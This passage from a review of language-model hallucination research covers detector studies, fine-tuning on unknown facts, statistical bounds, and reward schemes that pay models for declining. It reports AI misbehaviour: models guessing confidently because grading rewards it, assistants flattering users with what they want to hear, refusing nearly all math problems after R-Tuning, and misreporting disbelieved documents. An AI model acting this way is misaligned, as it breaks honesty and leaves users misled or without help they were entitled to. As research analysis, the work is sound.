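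Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text that had "hallucination" in their titles and were published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% used the word as summarization researchers had, to mean text unfaithful to its context, and 4% meant inconsistency within a response. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

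The researchers then tested 14 methods of detecting or correcting hallucinations on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using trivia and other factual questions. The table gives the mix of errors and the average results for the seven methods based on uncertainty. "Invited" means one of the instructions told the model it could say "I don't know".

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
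|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, not invited | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, invited | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Hallucination score, not invited | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score, invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, not invited | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Errors missed, invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Detected errors corrected, not invited | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Detected errors corrected, invited | 2% | 30% | 0% |

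The methods flagged statements of uncertainty more often than either kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues treat this as a failure, since a detector can seem effective by finding cases where the model admits doubt. Methods that read activations did comparatively well on confabulations, and methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected. Results varied greatly among methods, so small differences between these averages mean little.

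The labels make the detectors look worse than they are. The detectors received only the original question, but the "uncertainty" label applied if the model expressed doubt in response to any version of it. A model might confidently give 1923 when first asked about the bridge, then say "I don't know" when an instruction allows it. A detector that flags the first answer has found a confident error, even though the label is "uncertainty". The labels depend heavily on a single added instruction, which reduced confabulations from 36% to 4%.

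Semantic illusions have a similar problem because one correct answer is enough to count as knowledge. In the typical case, the Gemma model answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and the Llama model 13%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is 40% in ten attempts and 79% in 30. HACK requires six correct answers out of six, which is stricter but may miss knowledge that appears only when the question is worded differently.

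A correct later answer, even one that is not a guess, does not show that the model disbelieved its first answer. Kim and colleagues took the name "semantic illusion" from an experiment in which people are asked, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. They are not lying, even though a small change of wording would lead them to use that knowledge.

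## Whether hallucination is a defect or an alignment failure

If a model answers a question wrongly but gets it right after someone rewords it, missing knowledge did not cause the mistake. In other cases, the model never learned the fact or cannot do the task. An engineer could call all of these mistakes defects. Alignment researchers also ask whether training encouraged the false answer, and whether the model could have done better with the knowledge and abilities it had.

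### A test of reward and a test of ability

An error is an alignment failure under the *reward test* if the training objective scores it higher than an honest alternative, such as "I don't know". This test is close to the distinction Kenton and colleagues drew between deception and error. An error is an alignment failure under the *ability test* if the model could have done better. An error that meets neither condition is just a defect, a gap in knowledge or skill.

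Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave an example that fits the defect view. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the name as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the name out and found the single D, suggesting that V3 lacked a skill R1 had.

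The other example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is harder to excuse. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Ignorance explains why the dates were wrong, but not why the model gave a date at all. The changing answers suggest that it was guessing, even though the prompt allowed it not to answer.

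"Could have done better" can therefore mean that a model could have answered correctly or that it could have declined to answer. A model that never learned a birthday cannot state it, but it can decline to answer if it can detect that it lacks the information. Experiments by Kadavath and colleagues suggest that models often can detect this, though imperfectly. Noisy training data and random sampling can also produce false answers, and a model may have no indication that they are false.

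### Imitating answers beyond a model's knowledge

Schulman (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that imitating contractors' answers can teach a model to make things up. If a model does not know when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, copying an answer that gives 1932 still lowers its loss. From a few thousand such examples, it can learn to supply a date whenever someone asks for one, including for events whose dates it never learned.

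The opposite mismatch would also do harm, because a contractor who writes "I don't know" for a question the model could answer correctly trains it not to give answers it has learned. Contractors cannot avoid either problem by being careful, because they cannot see what the model has learned. Reinforcement learning might help because it scores the model's own answers, so the reward can depend on whether they were right.

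Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a similar point on an alignment forum: the human demonstrator may know more than the model. Goldberg (2023), an NLP researcher, wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that he had been puzzled for a while about why reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations, and this argument was one possible answer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described one of two types of hallucination as "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty. That type would fail the ability test, since the model has some sign of its ignorance but does not use it.

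Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2, a Google model. Their questions came from a database of facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. For each question, they prompted the model with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They classed the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

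They then trained the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Each model had to answer new questions from memory. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones, so the length of training mattered. When the researchers stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had memorized everything, they did a great deal. A simple formula fitted the results well:

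$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two counts $N$ cover only the examples the model has learned. In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

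Training only on unknown examples made the model worse at recalling facts that it had previously given correctly every time under greedy decoding. It still answered 95.6% of questions about these facts correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued to the end. Errors also increased on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could lead to more errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge.

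The experiment supports Schulman's argument but limits it, because the harm mostly appeared after more training than a careful developer would use. Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model and short answers. They also used falling accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, so some of the errors could come from damaged memory rather than a habit of invention. Kang and colleagues found more direct evidence of a habit, in that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies it saw with unfamiliar examples in training. Sun and colleagues pointed to a different mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They found that newly learned names became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like interference between memories.

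When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", the model made fewer errors. It answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, and correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%. Longer training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. The model had the same pretraining in both cases, so most of the extra errors under the original answers came from training it to answer questions it didn't know.

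### Why pretraining produces false statements

Pretraining can make a model state falsehoods even before contractors write any examples. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for *arbitrary* facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Their example is a social media post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules and apply them to new numbers.

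The proof uses a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the facts in a training set appear exactly once, about a fifth of the facts in future text will be absent from that set.

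A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much probability as they have in real text. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. Most of the probability it gives them therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

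where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The fraction in the formula is tiny for lunches, since so many false ones are possible. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it comes to about 0.82, so this version of the bound has no force there.

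The bound assumes that the training data is free of errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. It also leaves out prompts. Kalai and colleagues removed some of these restrictions in 2025 by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. In that task, half the examples are valid responses and half are random errors, and a program labels a response "valid" if the language model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own responses that are errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the program's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

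$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If the program mislabels 10% of the examples and the other two terms are small, at least about 20% of what the model generates must be wrong. The result covers errors caused by poor models as well as those caused by missing facts. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two lacks the context to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of".

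For arbitrary facts, the new version accounts for prompts and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%, less any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly as high as it can be.

They gave a reason to expect little miscalibration after pretraining. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss, and training tends to make such improvements. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. However, those tests measured confidence in the options A to D, while the proof concerns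 the probabilities of whole statements.

Researchers have questioned how far the bounds apply to real models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the strength of the relation varied widely between models and datasets, and drew only qualitative conclusions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The paper also separates the claim that some hallucination must occur from the claim about its rate, since a reader could accept the first and doubt the second.

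The bounds do not explain every invented fact either. Chatbots are notorious for making up academic references, but most real references appear many times on the web, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They suggested the model's limited capacity as one possible cause.

The bounds also don't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues described a system with a calculator and a database of answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues counted any mismatch with the correct output as hallucination, which presumably includes answering "I don't know". That would explain why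 both results can hold, though they seem to conflict.

By the reward test, much of this pretraining error counts as an alignment failure. The loss rewards a model for predicting text, and people who start writing a sentence about a lunch rarely end it by saying they don't know the rest. Kalai and Vempala expected even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy. But this is mild misalignment, because no developer expects prediction alone to produce an honest assistant. The more serious question is why the guesses survive later training, which developers design to make the assistant honest.

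Kalai and Vempala also connected their result to honesty, suggesting that a model may be said to "lie" when it contradicts its training data. They treated truthfulness and honesty as the same thing, although they cited Evans and colleagues, who had distinguished the two. A model that guesses a birthday that never appeared in its training data has no basis for the guess, but it may not have held any belief that the guess contradicts.

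### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued that hallucination persists largely because of how researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing is always better. Kalai and colleagues compared this to a student bluffing on an exam.

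"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Some of the benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. A developer who trains or chooses models by such scores will favor models that guess, just as training for higher CIDEr scores made some of the image captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues tested hallucinate more.

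The proposed remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The test sets a confidence target $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. "I don't know" earns 0. For a model whose answer has a probability $c$ of being right, answering pays only if

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad c > t.$$

A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under some targets and decline under others:

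| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The paper gives the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers, and hallucination researchers had used similar penalties before. Kalai and colleagues wanted each question's instructions to state the confidence target, because without one, a cautious model would suit some users and a bold model would suit others. When the target is stated, one model can do best at every target by adjusting when it answers, which they called *behavioral calibration*. An evaluator can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking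 the model for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues also wanted the penalty in tests that developers already care about, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence against dozens of others that reward guessing.

The incentive argument has gaps. Kalai and colleagues documented the grading rules but did not measure how much those rules affect what developers train their models to do. The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model is 95% sure the bridge opened in 1923 but is wrong, it will still answer at a confidence target of 0.9 and lose nine points. A model might also learn to be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty, and ordinary users rarely mention one.

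The three outcomes are also crude. They count a slightly wrong date the same as an invented medical dose, and they include no category for an answer that hedges or leaves out doubtful details. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, since plain accuracy still rewards a guess when the search fails.

Preference ratings can also reward falsehoods that users agree with. Müller and colleagues cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants systematically told users what they wanted to hear. Penalizing wrong answers on factual tests would not remove a reward for agreement elsewhere in training.

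### Training models to decline

If guessing comes from rewards, changing the rewards should reduce it. An early attempt was *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), by Katherine Tian and colleagues. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write several biographies of the same person or several answers to the same medical question, then scored the claims in each text and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. In one variant the scores came from comparing claims with Wikipedia, and in another from the model's own confidence, which required no outside source. Compared with Meta's chat version of the same model, their best models made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in medical answers.

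In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct reward for declining to answer. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −1, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. For comparison, they trained another version with only two reward values, which gave −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know".

The training method samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose a group has three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The three-way reward puts "I don't know" above the average, so the model becomes more likely to decline. The two-way reward gives all four responses −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. If a group instead has one correct answer and three responses of "I don't know", both rewards make the model less likely to decline. The two-way reward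 can therefore reduce how often the model declines, but it can't increase it.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, on questions from the CRAG benchmark. The table gives its CRAG results as percentages of all questions, first when the model answered from memory and then when it was given retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from memory | Declined, from memory | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Declined, with documents |
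|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Imitation raised the error rate most when the model had to answer from memory, as Schulman's argument predicts. It also lowered the share of correct answers, so the model was doing more than guessing where it would otherwise have declined to answer. But the two-way reward also almost eliminated declining. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not solve Schulman's problem, because the outcome depends on how the reward scores "I don't know". Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and colleagues for the point that rewarding only correctness penalizes abstention.

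The model trained with the three-way reward gave fewer correct answers than the one trained with the two-way reward, by 3.7 points with documents and 4.1 without. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the three-way model declined to answer 84.5% and answered 15.5% wrong. Models trained by imitation or with the two-way reward answered nearly all of them wrong.

Labeling questions in advance worked less well than the three-way reward. In a method called R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to every training question and used "I don't know" as the correct response if all 256 were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model declined 91.3% of the questions and solved only 2.4%, although it had solved 83.0% before this training. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and got 12.7% wrong, down from 16.3% before training, so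 it had learned something more specific than to refuse unfamiliar tasks.

The choice of reward is still a judgment about how harmful errors are. Giving half a point for declining cut wrong answers on CRAG to 15.8% but raised the share of questions declined to 33.7%. Wei and colleagues thought 0 was the best reward for declining, but their main score used the same scheme, subtracting wrong answers from correct ones and giving nothing for "I don't know". A hospital might reasonably prefer the more cautious model trained with the half-point reward.

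These results are the best evidence that many confident errors are avoidable. The two training runs started from the same model and used the same questions, but one reward scheme produced more than three times as many wrong answers from memory as the other. The untrained model could already recognize its own ignorance to some extent. When Wei and colleagues sampled more answers from it and took the most common one, it made fewer errors and declined more often. This weakens a possible defense of the defect view, that the model lacked this skill until it was trained with the three-way reward.

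### Error rates in recent assistants

Assistants with similar plain accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. In a 2025 post about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show those results with the scoring rule's penalties applied.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average score, penalty 1 | Average score, penalty 3 |
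|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 | −2.01 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 | −0.56 |

o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5 thinking mini but made almost three times as many errors. The two models answered about the same share of questions correctly, so a difference in knowledge probably does not explain the gap in errors. Most of the gap seems to come from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess, which supports the incentive view. GPT-5 thinking mini was still wrong more often than right when it answered. Neither model was told about the penalties, so the scores do not measure how well either could adjust to them.

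The 2026 test by Şenol and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Nearly all the models were good at finding information in a document, but their scores on unanswerable questions varied widely. If restraint came automatically with general ability, those scores should have been closer together. But the test cannot show why a particular model answered, and a model that mistakes an invented person for a real one may have had no indication that it was guessing.

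Users also notice how an assistant presents its claims. Müller and colleagues had 193 people question chatbots in sessions designed to provoke hallucinations, then rate the chatbots from −1 to 1. Participants rated factual accuracy 0.34 on average and non-deceptive presentation 0.09. Nobody checked the answers, so the ratings reflect impressions, but they suggest that people object more to misplaced confidence than to error.

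### Errors about a supplied text

The statistical argument is weakest for hallucination in its original sense. Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason why a model should add unsupported claims to a summary, because such claims can be filtered out by checking the summary against its source. A model that has the memo about the bridge in its prompt does not need to have seen the opening year in training. By the ability test, an unfaithful summary therefore looks more like an alignment failure than a wrong birthday does.

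This is not true of every such error. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters of "DEEPSEEK" even though they were also in the prompt. Checking is also imperfect, as the mistakes of consistency metrics show, so a developer cannot filter out everything the source does not support.

The reward test gives different results for different training methods. A summarizer trained to imitate reference summaries that contain unsupported facts gets a lower loss for adding such facts, whether or not it could have followed the article. Zahraei and colleagues found that preference training made Tulu 3 more likely to contradict documents it disbelieved. Its developers may have wanted it to resist false claims about safety, and a summary that reverses such a claim serves that aim but misreports the document. Whether that is misalignment depends on whether the user wanted to know what the document said or what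 was true.
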